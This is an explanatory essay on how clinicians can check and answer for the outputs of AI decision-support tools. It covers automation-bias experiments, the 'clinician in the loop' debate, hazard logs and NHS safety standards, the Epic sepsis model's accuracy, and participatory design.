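# Designing AI decision-support tools so that users can check the outputs and answer for them

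## What checking an AI output requires of a person

AI decision-support tools give a clinician a score, an alert, a mark on an image, a recommendation or a draft, and leave the decision to the clinician. Hospitals and clinics use them to predict sepsis, read scans, suggest diagnoses and write up records. All of these tools are sometimes wrong. The usual safeguard is a person who is expected to notice the wrong outputs and answer for the results of any they miss. Whether it is fair to give someone that job depends on what they can see, what they know and how much time they have. The people who design, buy and run the tool decide much of that in advance.

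Clinicians mostly see four kinds of AI output. A risk score or alert attaches a number or a warning to a patient. The Epic Sepsis Model, for example, warns staff that an inpatient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, hundreds of US hospitals deployed the model before anyone had evaluated it independently. An image mark highlights part of a picture, such as a possible polyp during a colonoscopy. A recommendation proposes a conclusion or an action, as when a doctor describes a case to a chatbot such as ChatGPT and gets back a likely diagnosis and the tests to order. Drafted text is a note, letter or summary that a person approves before it enters the record.

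*AI Is Already Writing in NHS Records. Who Pays When It's Wrong?*, published in the newsletter rationals, describes one such draft from London in 2025. A man in his mid-twenties had gone to hospital with severe tonsillitis. Annie, a tool made by the company Anima Health, summarised the episode as likely angina and added a diagnosis of type 2 diabetes and a list of drugs with doses. According to the NHS, the staff member checking the summary spotted problems, got distracted, and saved the original instead of the corrected version. The man then received an invitation to diabetic eye screening, and a nurse questioned the entry at a routine blood test the next day. A residual error is a wrong output that passes the user's check and takes effect, as this one did.

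### Verification, reliance and answerability

Verifying an output means comparing it with evidence other than the tool's own claims. For example, a person can verify an AI summary of a hospital letter by reading it against the letter. Rereading the summary and finding it plausible does not verify it, because a fluent false summary seems as plausible as a true one.

Overreliance is accepting a wrong output, and underreliance is rejecting a right one. Appropriate reliance means accepting right outputs and rejecting wrong ones, which is much harder than being generally trusting or generally sceptical. Most of the concern in medicine is about overreliance, but underreliance is common too. Medical Economics reports that roughly 75% of studies on the topic found people distrusting and overriding algorithmic advice even when they knew it was more accurate, and that the effect is strongest among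 highly trained experts. An override, a user's decision to depart from the tool's output, may therefore be correct or mistaken, and a count of overrides does not show how many were correct.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion despite contrary evidence (an error of commission) or to miss what the machine did not flag (an error of omission). Errors of omission are harder to guard against, because a scan with no marks looks the same whether the tool is right or has missed a tumour. In an eye-tracking experiment that Sánchez reviews, ten NHS breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the software missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) was 71% unaided and 39% with the software. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* adds that the readers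 looked at those cancers less often and for less time. The size of the drop is uncertain because the sample was small and the researchers deliberately included many errors in the test set.

When people call a clinician "responsible" for an AI-assisted decision, they often confuse answerability, professional accountability and liability. Answerability means being able and obliged to give reasons for the decision. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* says patients should be able to find out who is answerable, learn the reasons, ask for a human to reconsider and get a harmful decision put right. Professional accountability is owed to the bodies that license clinicians and can discipline them. The US Federation of State Medical Boards took a strict position on this in a 2024 policy: "The physician is ultimately responsible for the use of AI" (quoted in Ashoo, 2026, *Can Physicians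 Still Verify AI?*). Liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm, but separate rules determine who ends up paying.

Any one of these can exist without the others. A hospital may compensate a patient for a decision that nobody on the ward can explain and no licensing board ever examines. Of these, answerability depends most directly on verification, because "the computer suggested it" describes what happened but gives no reason for accepting the suggestion. Sánchez endorses a rule from the ethicist Daniel Sokol that clinicians should be able to justify accepting or rejecting a recommendation on grounds other than that the system produced it.

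### Four conditions for a real check

Published lists of what makes oversight meaningful overlap heavily. Duke Health's *Comment* summarises a commentary by Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen, which lists knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and the practical ability to intervene. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* adds that the clinician must be able to inspect the underlying clinical information, which the first list leaves implicit. If the ability to intervene is counted as part of authority, the two lists together give four conditions: evidence independent of the tool, the skill to judge it, time to do so, and authority to depart from the output.

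*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) describes a case in which an endocrinologist examines a thyroid by ultrasound and judges a nodule to be a benign cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. A real check is possible because the endocrinologist has the image and knows how to read it.

A person's check on an AI output is useful only if they have independent evidence, the skill to interpret it, enough time, and the authority to act on what they find. A family doctor who receives only a tool's verdict on a thyroid nodule has no independent evidence and can only decide whether to believe it. Adding the ultrasound images doesn't help if the doctor never learned to read them. An endocrinologist can read them, but in a clinic running an hour late will probably glance at the flag and refer the patient for biopsy. Even if the endocrinologist looks properly and concludes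 that the tool is wrong, this changes nothing if the clinic's protocol sends every flagged nodule to biopsy.

Users rarely lack authority this plainly, but a right to override is weak if using it only brings the user trouble. In the original case, the endocrinologist may overrule the tool but must then document the decision, reassure the patient and justify the missing biopsy. If the nodule proves malignant, the patient is harmed and the clinician faces a claim for delayed diagnosis. Accepting the flag exposes the patient to an unnecessary procedure but causes the clinician much less trouble.

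### Two experiments on qualified users

Two experiments suggest that the four conditions are not enough. In both, the participants had evidence to look at, relevant training and complete freedom to disagree.

For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of breast findings that guides the next step in care. An interface showed a suggested category for each mammogram, supposedly from an AI system but actually chosen by the researchers. The suggestions were all correct for the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists grounds to trust them, but wrong for 12 of the remaining 40. Eleven of the radiologists were inexperienced, 11 were moderately experienced and 5 were very experienced. The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years of practice, according to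 RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

| Readers | Rated correctly, suggestion right | Rated correctly, suggestion wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

Experience helped, but the most senior readers still got more than half of the mammograms that the tool had mislabelled wrong, despite years of reading such images. The inexperienced readers were also significantly more likely than either other group to follow the tool when it suggested a category higher than the true one, the sort of error that sends healthy women for further tests.

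Every reading in the table was assisted, so the gap between the columns combines the benefit of correct suggestions with the harm of incorrect ones. The readers might also have misread some of these mammograms without help. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals in which incorrect AI advice pushed accuracy significantly below the unaided baseline, so at least some of the harm is real. This harm does not seem specific to AI. In an experiment that Sánchez cites, the same incorrect advice impaired physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether the researchers attributed it to an AI system or to a human expert.

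The radiologists may not have known enough about how AI fails. Between June and August 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Pakistan with physicians who had studied this, first reported in the preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 participants had completed 20 hours of training on what large language models (the text-generating systems behind chatbots) can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to work through six written cases, using ordinary diagnostic resources and, if they chose, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians received unaltered recommendations. For the other 22, the researchers had planted mistakes in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Mistakes planted in this way to measure whether users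 catch them are called seeded errors. The trial's registry entry, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the ones used here as subtle, clinically significant and identifiable by trained doctors.

The scoring plan in Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Trust or Verify?* (2025) rewarded reasoning as well as the final answer. Participants earned points for plausible diagnoses, the findings that supported and opposed each one, their top diagnosis and sensible next steps. Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each came from.

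Physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those who received some recommendations with deliberately inserted errors scored 73.3%, a statistically adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). On the top diagnosis alone, the averages were 90.5% and 76.1%, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points. The registered plan compares the groups across all their cases, including three in which both groups saw sound advice. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was roughly double the average. Use of the tool was voluntary, and about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

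The trial cannot show whether training works because, as Sánchez points out, it had no untrained group for comparison. Untrained physicians might have lost 14 points too, or 30. But the result does show that completing a course is not proof that staff will catch errors. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a second trial by the same team, on whether cues in the interface reduce the effect.

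### What simulated cases and high error rates can show

Both experiments used artificial cases with no patient at stake, and both served up far more errors than a hospital would tolerate: 12 of 40 suggestions in one, three of six in the other. A little arithmetic shows what this does to the findings. Let *e* be the share of a tool's outputs that are wrong, and *m* the share of those wrong outputs that users let through. The share of all outputs that end as residual errors is then

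$$r = e \times m$$

In the mammography experiment, the researchers fixed *e*, the tool's error rate, at 0.30 for the main set. Inexperienced readers misrated at most about 0.8 of the wrongly labelled mammograms (*m*), leaving up to 24 residual errors per 100 readings. With the same *m*, a hypothetical tool that is wrong 2% of the time would leave up to 1.6 per 100. The experiments were meant to investigate *m*, and they don't estimate how often harm occurs in practice because that also depends on *e*.

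Even *m* may differ in the clinic, and it is unclear in which direction. Real consequences might make people more careful, but AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that clinicians may become less vigilant when a model rarely errs and so miss the few errors it makes. If so, a test with many errors would overstate how well people catch them in practice, because participants have more chances to become suspicious.

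Frequent errors do not guarantee suspicion, either. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave 48 physicians an AI system for classifying heart sounds and lowered its reliability in steps from 90% to zero. Only 12.5% of the physicians volunteered that the system had got worse, and 37.5% said so when asked directly. This too was a laboratory task, and the failure was much more abrupt than most in real use. All this work suggests that qualified people are susceptible to wrong advice even when they could in principle refute it. A hospital would have to measure how susceptible they are to a particular tool on a particular ward.

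### The dispute over the "clinician in the loop"

Toro-Tobon and colleagues see this sort of weakness as a problem for current policy. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before acting on them, an arrangement borrowed from engineering and often called "clinician in the loop". They object that this rests on a "fragile assumption" that people already working at the limits of their time and attention can care for patients while also reliably detecting and correcting the errors of complex systems whose reasoning they cannot see. If the assumption fails, the arrangement moves responsibility for the safety of AI from developers to doctors and gives patients an unreliable failsafe.

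The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) summarises an article by the legal scholar W. Nicholson Price II, who argues that most clinicians lack the expertise or the time to evaluate medical AI. He adds that the shortage of time is worst in poorly funded settings, where local testing of the tools is also weakest. Clinicians would miss some errors however much time they had, because they see alerts one patient at a time and a tool's error rates only become clear across many patients. Sánchez reports that when researchers checked the sepsis model against 38,455 hospitalisations, it had missed two thirds of sepsis episodes and about 88% of its alerts were false.

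The regulators still have a case for human oversight, and it is stronger than the phrase "human in the loop" suggests. Tools fail in different ways depending on where they are used. Price describes a pneumonia detector that worked at the hospital that developed it but failed elsewhere, because it had learned features of the building's environment instead of the disease. Someone who knows the patient and the place can notice some of these failures. FDA guidance accordingly asks that clinicians be able to "review the basis for each recommendation and apply their own judgment". *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* reports that the EU's AI Act asks designers to build oversight into the system, with controls to pause or override it. This oversight should be proportionate to the risk and carried out by qualified people. *A health-conformant reading of the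 GDPR’s right* explains that European data-protection law also gives patients a right to some human intervention in automated decisions about them, to safeguard their autonomy and protect them from opaque or discriminatory decisions.

Some of the best trial results also come from arrangements that keep a clinician in charge. In a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 screened against 5.0 under standard double reading, and their reading workload fell by 44%, according to Sánchez. The trial is good evidence for combining radiologists with AI, but weaker evidence that the radiologists checked the AI effectively, because the figures do not show how many of its errors they caught. But a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which Medical Economics cites, found that teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone or the better of the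 two working separately.

Another argument for keeping the clinician does not depend on catching errors. *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (UVA Research News, 2026) summarises an article in which the physicians Parsons and Rodman contend that an AI, however accurate it becomes, cannot take on the responsibilities of weighing a patient's circumstances, accepting risk and owning the outcome. This is compatible with the complaint by Toro-Tobon and colleagues, which concerns the doctor's role in detecting errors, because Parsons and Rodman are defending the doctor's role in making the decision. Problems arise when an institution treats the fact that a doctor makes the decision as proof that someone is catching the AI's errors.

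Much of the dispute is therefore about what anyone may assume about the reviewer. A rule that clinicians must be able to review the basis of a recommendation places demands on the product and the workplace at least as much as on the clinician. In the long run, Price would go further and have regulators test tools for use with minimal clinician oversight, with experts auditing random samples of the tools' work. As long as clinicians stay in the loop, he asks regulators and hospitals to give them clear and limited roles, with training and continuing support.

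### Which remedies researchers propose

Surprisingly little of the large literature on people working with clinical AI concerns how to make checking its outputs effective. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) screened 17,463 records, included 140 empirical studies published between January 2015 and October 2025, and counted how many of those studies proposed each kind of safeguard.

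| Proposed remedy | Studies out of 140 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations of the AI's reasoning | 24 | 17% |
| Onboarding and training | 14 | 10% |
| Ways to contest and override outputs | 11 | 8% |
| Governance frameworks with roles and escalation routes | 6 | 4% |
| Records of when and how AI influenced a decision | 6 | 4% |
| Monitoring for declining performance | 6 | 4% |

These are counts of proposals, which are easy to make. Strong and colleagues found that studies often discussed accountability and patient safety but rarely evaluated them. Thirteen papers maintained that the clinician remains responsible, but only two noted that vendors, developers and workflow designers increasingly shape the decisions for which the clinician answers.

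Of the 57 studies that measured trust, 41 asked people how much they trusted the tool, 17 observed what they did with its advice, and 6 compared their reliance on the tool with whether it was right (some used more than one method). Only the last method directly tests whether that reliance was appropriate. This limits what the review's headline figure, that 86% of studies reported positive findings, can show about appropriate reliance. Strong and colleagues also warn against treating the figure as an estimate of clinical effectiveness.

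The ranking of remedies is odd given the four conditions. Explanations rank first, but an explanation generated by the tool is another claim by the tool, and it helps users verify an output only if it leads them to something they can inspect themselves. The evidence on explanations is also mixed. Of 53 studies that examined explanations or displays of uncertainty, 38 reported better interpretability and accuracy, and 22 found that the format mattered, with some styles adding mental load or causing overreliance. Training ranks second, and Qazi's physicians had 20 hours of it. The list does not include more time for the person doing the checking.

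## Deciding which outputs a person can usefully check

Before anyone designs a screen, makers and hospitals can use hazard analysis to estimate how long a check will take and whether it is likely to work. In a hazard analysis, engineers list the ways a product could hurt people and decide what will prevent each one. For a decision-support tool, the list has to include wrong outputs, and the team has to ask how a user would find out that each one was wrong.

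### From intended use to a list of errors

The analysis starts with the tool's intended use, meaning which patients it is for, who receives the output and what that person should do with it. "Helps clinicians detect sepsis" is too vague to analyse. "Alerts the ward nurse that an adult inpatient may be developing sepsis, so that the nurse examines the patient" is better because it identifies who will check the output and what evidence they will have.

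The team then lists how each output can be wrong. Developers can find many of the errors without involving patients. *Before the Clinic* (Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher, 2025) recommends testing a model with missing data, on separate subgroups of patients, on data newer than its training data and on data from another institution. It also recommends testing calibration, which is how closely the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The team adds any problems these tests reveal to the list, and clinicians will think of others because they know how the ward works.

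For each error, the team rates the harm, identifies the evidence that would reveal it and estimates how long someone would need to look. A shortened version for a sepsis alert might look like this:

| Wrong output | Possible harm | Evidence that would reveal it | Cost of looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert for a patient without sepsis | Needless tests and antibiotics, less time for other patients | Examination, vital signs, blood results | Minutes per alert |
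| No alert for a patient with sepsis | Late treatment, possibly death | The same, but nothing prompts anyone to look | Regular observation of every patient |
| Alert after treatment has begun | Wasted attention | Drug chart | Seconds |
| Unreliable score because a blood test is missing | False reassurance | List of outstanding tests | Seconds, if staff know to look |

A nurse can check a sepsis alert by examining the patient, but when the tool misses a patient, there is no alert to check. Missed patients are protected only if the ward keeps watching for sepsis as if it had no tool. A hospital that cuts back on routine observations after buying the tool removes that protection, even if a person still reviews every alert.

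### Hazard logs, safety cases and the standards behind them

A hazard log is a running record of each hazard, its risk, the measures that control it and the evidence that they work. A safety case is the argument, based on that evidence, that the product is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting.

ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices (third edition, 2019), requires manufacturers to identify hazards, estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, control the risks, confirm that the controls work and keep collecting information once the product is in use. Manufacturers must consider a safer design first, then protective measures, and only then warnings and training. A line in the manual telling clinicians to review every output belongs in the last group.

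IEC 62304, published in 2006 and amended in 2015, covers the life cycle of medical software. It has three safety classes, based on how severe an injury the software could contribute to, with stricter development and testing requirements for the higher classes. During maintenance, manufacturers must investigate reported problems and assess changes before releasing them.

In England, the NHS has one standard for makers of health IT, DCB0129, and another for the organisations that use it, DCB0160. The current versions, 4.2 and 3.2 respectively, both date from 2018, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. Under DCB0129, a manufacturer must manage each clinical risk in proportion to its size, maintain safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer. DCB0160 puts similar duties on the hospital or practice. NHS England's *Complying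 with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* tells adopters to confirm that the developer has complied with DCB0129, think through how they will use the technology, carry out their own clinical risk assessment and reject any product that does not meet the standards.

Health bodies currently have a duty to "have regard to" the standards, which is weaker than a duty to comply, according to the review document. The developers' version of the NHS England guidance nevertheless describes compliance as legally required. Parliament has since created a duty to comply and extended it to IT suppliers, and NHS England expects future revisions of the standards to use these powers. NHS England also acknowledges that the current standards do not adequately address the risks of AI. A consultation on revising the standards closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management*.

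Even so, the paperwork can help human review by turning a vague expectation into a task that someone has to provide staff and time for. Suppose a company makes a tool that summarises hospital letters. Its hazard log lists invented diagnoses as a hazard, and the control is for staff to check summaries against the original letters. A practice that buys the tool should copy this control into its own log, decide who will do the checking and give them time for it. If staff have no time to check, the maker's safety case does not hold at that practice, however good the tool is.

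The documents have to change with the product. NHS England's *Clinical Safety*, a set of requirements for suppliers, specifies a timestamped or version-controlled log that follows each hazard from detection through evaluation and mitigation to monitoring. A 2024 letter from the patient safety minister, quoted in Digital Health News' *NHS England launches digital clinical safety standards review*, confirms that the duty to manage risk extends to version upgrades. An upgrade can make a tool more accurate overall but introduce a kind of error that staff have never seen, so the team has to reassess what evidence would reveal each error.

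### How many errors get through

Multiplying the residual-error rate by the number of outputs gives the number of wrong outputs that take effect:

$$R = N \times e \times m$$

Here *N* is the number of outputs and, as before, *e* is the tool's error rate and *m* is the share of its errors that users miss. A hospital can estimate *e* by auditing outputs, as researchers have done for AI-written notes, but it has to measure *m* on its own staff.

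A hypothetical hospital's tool produces 50,000 outputs a year, of which 2%, or 1,000, are wrong. Staff catch 40% of these errors, so 600 get through. A better model then halves the error rate to 1%, or 500 errors, but staff see fewer mistakes, relax, and catch only 10%, so 450 get through. The hospital is safer than before, almost entirely because of the better model. Even with no checking, 500 errors would get through, fewer than the 600 that got through with the old model and checking.

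At 30 seconds each, the checks take about 417 hours a year with either model. Staff catch 400 errors a year with the old model, so finding each one takes about an hour, but they catch only 50 with the new model, at more than eight hours each. That could still be worthwhile if the errors are deadly, but the hospital should compare it with what else the staff could do in that time.

Totals like these give every error the same weight, even though a tenfold overdose is more harmful than a misspelt street name. It is better to apply the formula separately to each entry in the hazard log, because both the harm and the chance of catching the error differ between entries.

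### Why rare errors are harder to notice

The drop from 40% to 10% is made up, but there is good reason to expect a drop. In visual search tasks, such as looking for weapons in luggage scans or tumours in X-rays, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Searchers who hardly ever find anything give up sooner and need stronger evidence before they report something.

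This is partly a reasonable response to the odds. Suppose an unusual phrase is ten times as common in wrong drafts as in right ones. If 2% of drafts are wrong, a draft containing the phrase has about a 17% chance of being wrong, which justifies opening the patient's record. If only 0.2% are wrong, the chance is about 2%, and a busy doctor who has learned that such suspicions are rarely right will probably read on.

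Searching an image for a target differs somewhat from checking an AI's conclusion, so the size of the effect may be different in a particular tool than in the laboratory. The direction is probably the same, and it matches AHRQ's warning about vigilance. If so, a hospital should not assume that the catch rate it measured on an old model still applies to a better one. It would do better to have people concentrate on outputs that are more likely to be wrong, or would do more harm if they were, than to ask for the same quick look at everything.

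### When checking is worth the effort

People also check less when checking is hard work. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that overreliance is often a strategic choice rather than an inevitable result of how people think. On their account, people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of getting the answer right, and accept the AI's suggestion when checking doesn't seem worth it.

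In five experiments, 731 online workers had to work out which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion. Others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze, and whenever the suggestion was wrong, the route passed through a wall.

In the first experiment, the highlighted route made no difference on small mazes, which people could easily solve by themselves. On the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the suggestion. Following a line to see whether it hits a wall is much easier than solving a maze of that size. In later experiments, explanations reduced overreliance more when they were easier to check, and higher pay for correct answers also reduced it.

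People generally check an output when checking takes clearly less effort than doing the task themselves and being right matters enough to them. A hazard analysis should therefore compare the time needed for a check with the time needed for the whole task. An endoscopist can check a mark on a possible polyp by looking at that spot. But a doctor who wants to check that a summary of a 200-page record has left out nothing important has to read the record, which the summary was meant to make unnecessary.

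*Moving beyond the AI sales pitch* (Habli, Sujan and Lawton, 2024) describes a dilemma for clinicians whom developers place at the end of an AI's decision process. They can either check every case, repeating much of the work they would have done without the tool, or give up some control and trust it.

The maze experiments tested explanations under favourable conditions, though. Participants needed no specialist knowledge, and every wrong suggestion came with a route that exposed the mistake. A clinical tool can give a wrong answer with an explanation that looks sound. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence for the general account of why people check outputs than for any particular kind of explanation in a hospital.

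### When a reviewer improves on the tool

The residual-error formula leaves out one cost of review: reviewers sometimes change outputs that were right. If they wrongly change a share *f* of the right outputs, the number of errors after review is

$$N \times [\,e \times m + (1-e) \times f\,]$$

Review reduces the total number of errors only if staff correct more errors than they introduce. In the hypothetical hospital with the old model, review adds errors overall once staff wrongly change more than about one in 120 correct outputs. With the new model, the limit is about one in 1,000. Reviewers therefore have to be more careful as a tool improves.

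*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro et al., 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023, found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) puts this shortfall at 0.23 standard deviations. The result depended heavily on which was better alone. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, but where the AI outperformed people, the combination fell short of the AI alone by 0.54.

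Those experiments predate the current models, and their average combines losses and gains. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), the losses were in decision tasks and the gains were in content-creation tasks. It also reports that the studies from 2022 and 2023, taken on their own, showed no overall effect. But newer evidence has not overturned the main finding. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that updates itself as new studies appear, also finds that people working with AI do better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the person or the AI is better alone.

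A reviewer can still be useful when the tool is more accurate on average. A doctor who is worse than the tool at reading scans may know that the patient had surgery last month, which may not be in the tool's input. The hazard analysis has to establish what information the reviewer has that the tool lacks. If there is none, the reviewer's disagreements are more likely to be mistakes than corrections.

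### The Epic sepsis model

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2021 by Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan, found that the Epic Sepsis Model missed two thirds of sepsis cases. The model still flagged 6,971 hospitalisations, 18% of the total. Most of the flagged patients who had sepsis received timely antibiotics anyway, and only 183 did not. Staff would therefore have had to assess about 38 flagged patients to find one whom the alert could have helped.

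Epic had reported much better performance for its sepsis prediction tool than researchers found. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis differently, using billing codes, a definition he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, and three evaluations appeared in 2026. Wong, Currey and colleagues compared both versions at four US health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). Tuttle, Maas and colleagues studied the new version at Tufts Medicine in Boston without adapting it to local data (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*). Dutta, McMurry and colleagues trained it on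 local data at Mass General Brigham and ran it without showing clinicians the scores (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*). The AUROC in the table is the probability that the model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Setting | Version | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
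|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2018–19 | 1 | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Four health systems | 1 | 0.65–0.84 | 60% (fixed by researchers) | 7–14% |
| Four health systems | 2, adapted locally | 0.82–0.92 | 60% (fixed by researchers) | 13–26% |
| Tufts Medicine | 2, not adapted | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |
| Mass General Brigham | 2, trained locally | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |

The studies used different definitions and alert thresholds, so the fairest comparison is between the two versions at the same four health systems. The new version performed better at every site. But at the best site, about three in four flagged patients did not have sepsis, and at all four sites the model failed to flag 40% of cases at the researchers' threshold. Epic also advises against using scores from the first hour of a hospital stay for patients without a blood count, and at the Michigan site 30% of sepsis patients met the criteria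 for sepsis before they had a usable score.

The burden looks heavier if one counts alerts instead of patients, because the model recalculates each score every 15 minutes. Wong and colleagues estimate that staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that begins within the next 12 hours. If a proper check took five minutes (an invented figure), each case would require roughly two to three hours of checking. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts for a few hours, but note that this cannot make the alerts more accurate.

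When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting further alerts for eight hours after each one, the AUROC for individual predictions fell from 0.62 to 0.53, close to guessing. They attribute the drop to early false alerts silencing later ones that would have come when the patient was about to develop sepsis. The study is a preprint from a single regional system, and the model would probably have done better with local training, but any hospital that plans to mute alerts should first test how muting affects accuracy.

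Whether the new version is worth staff's attention depends on what they have to do when they get an alert. Wong and colleagues count four to eight alerts per sepsis case over a whole hospital stay. That may be acceptable if an alert only adds the patient to a watchlist, but it is much harder to justify if each one calls a nurse away from another patient. Their study was not designed to show whether the model saves lives. Habli and colleagues point out that existing systems without AI already identify many deteriorating patients, and that staff do not always escalate treatment as a result. If failure to escalate is the main problem on a particular ward, a more accurate alert will not help much.

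### What to do when a check cannot work

Sometimes nobody can check an output in the time available, or the check would catch too little to be worth doing. The least drastic response is to narrow the tool's task. A summarising tool could be limited to copying diagnoses from a letter, without inferring new ones, so that staff only have to compare two short lists. A sepsis model could produce a daily watchlist instead of interrupting staff, or run only in departments where it has performed well in local testing.

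Software can also do part of the checking, if it uses evidence the tool did not generate. A simple program could compare every drug and dose in a draft with the prescribing record and block the draft if they disagree. It would not get tired or distracted, as the member of staff in London did, but it would catch only the kinds of error its designers had anticipated. Asking the model to review its own draft is a much weaker check, because it may repeat the mistake.

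A more radical option is to let the tool act alone where the evidence shows that it is safe. Habli and colleagues describe decision referral, in which an AI makes the decisions it can make with high certainty and leaves the others to clinicians. Nobody rechecks the AI's decisions one by one, and clinicians keep full control of the cases left to them. The AI's share can grow as the evidence improves. Decision referral may reduce clinicians' work by less than the AI's share of cases, because the AI takes the easiest ones. It also conflicts with the NHS guidance that Habli and colleagues cite, which requires a human to make the final decision.

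If none of these options is safe, the hospital should drop the output. Dropping it is easier before the hospital has signed a contract and reorganised a clinic around the tool.

The policy scholar Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that people are mostly unable to do the checking these policies expect of them. He argues that the policies also cause harm, because they make faulty systems look acceptable and let agencies and vendors shift responsibility onto frontline staff. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, with public review before adoption.

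Much of Green's argument about government also applies to hospitals. In the experiments on mammograms and on ChatGPT's advice, qualified people accepted errors they had the training to catch. His demand for evidence also fits easily into a hazard log, where "a clinician reviews the output" would need evidence that it works, like any other control.

The case for keeping clinician review is strongest where clinicians have information that the tool lacks. For example, Habli and colleagues note that the electronic data omit the "end of the bed" test, the impression a clinician forms by looking at the patient. Removing the clinician also requires evidence that many hospitals would struggle to produce. *Toward a responsible future* (2024), the result of a consensus process with more than 200 participants, describes a lack of established methods for evaluating AI tools before and after deployment.

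Green's critique is therefore a better argument against relying on untested review than for removing it. Even if staff miss most of a tool's errors, the tool may not be safe without their review. A hospital should have to show that the review catches errors if it wants to keep it, or that the tool's unreviewed errors are rare and mild enough to accept if it wants to remove it. If it can do neither, it should not use the tool for that task.

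## Involving clinicians and patients in the design

To analyse hazards, a team needs to know what evidence users will have and how long a check will take. Developers can only guess at both from their desks. A nurse may know that the examination room is too bright for good photographs, and a ward doctor may know that nobody will act on a certain score. Participatory design, also called co-design, involves such people while the team can still change the design.

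The team starts by watching people do the task in its usual setting. It records who makes each decision and what information they use. It then builds rough prototypes, tries them on realistic cases, including some where the output is wrong, and revises them. Some users then stay in the group that approves later changes.

### Watching the work

In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026) wanted to support doctors treating sepsis in intensive care. Before showing anyone an AI tool, two of the researchers joined six care teams on their morning rounds in four hospitals. They noted how the teams made decisions and afterwards asked clinicians about the day's hardest cases.

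Clinicians told the researchers that the first treatments for suspected sepsis largely follow protocols, so AI advice was unlikely to change much at that stage. Doctors differed far more over how much fluid to give and when to withdraw treatments as a patient recovered. The researchers therefore chose complicated patients for their next study. They also prepared several kinds of AI information, because doctors with different habits needed different help.

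Observation also reveals practical problems that accuracy tests miss. A well-known example comes from Thailand, which had about 200 retina specialists for some 4.5 million people with diabetes, which can cause blindness. Nurses in local clinics photographed patients' eyes for specialists to examine, and Google had built an AI system that could read the photographs on the spot. Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020).

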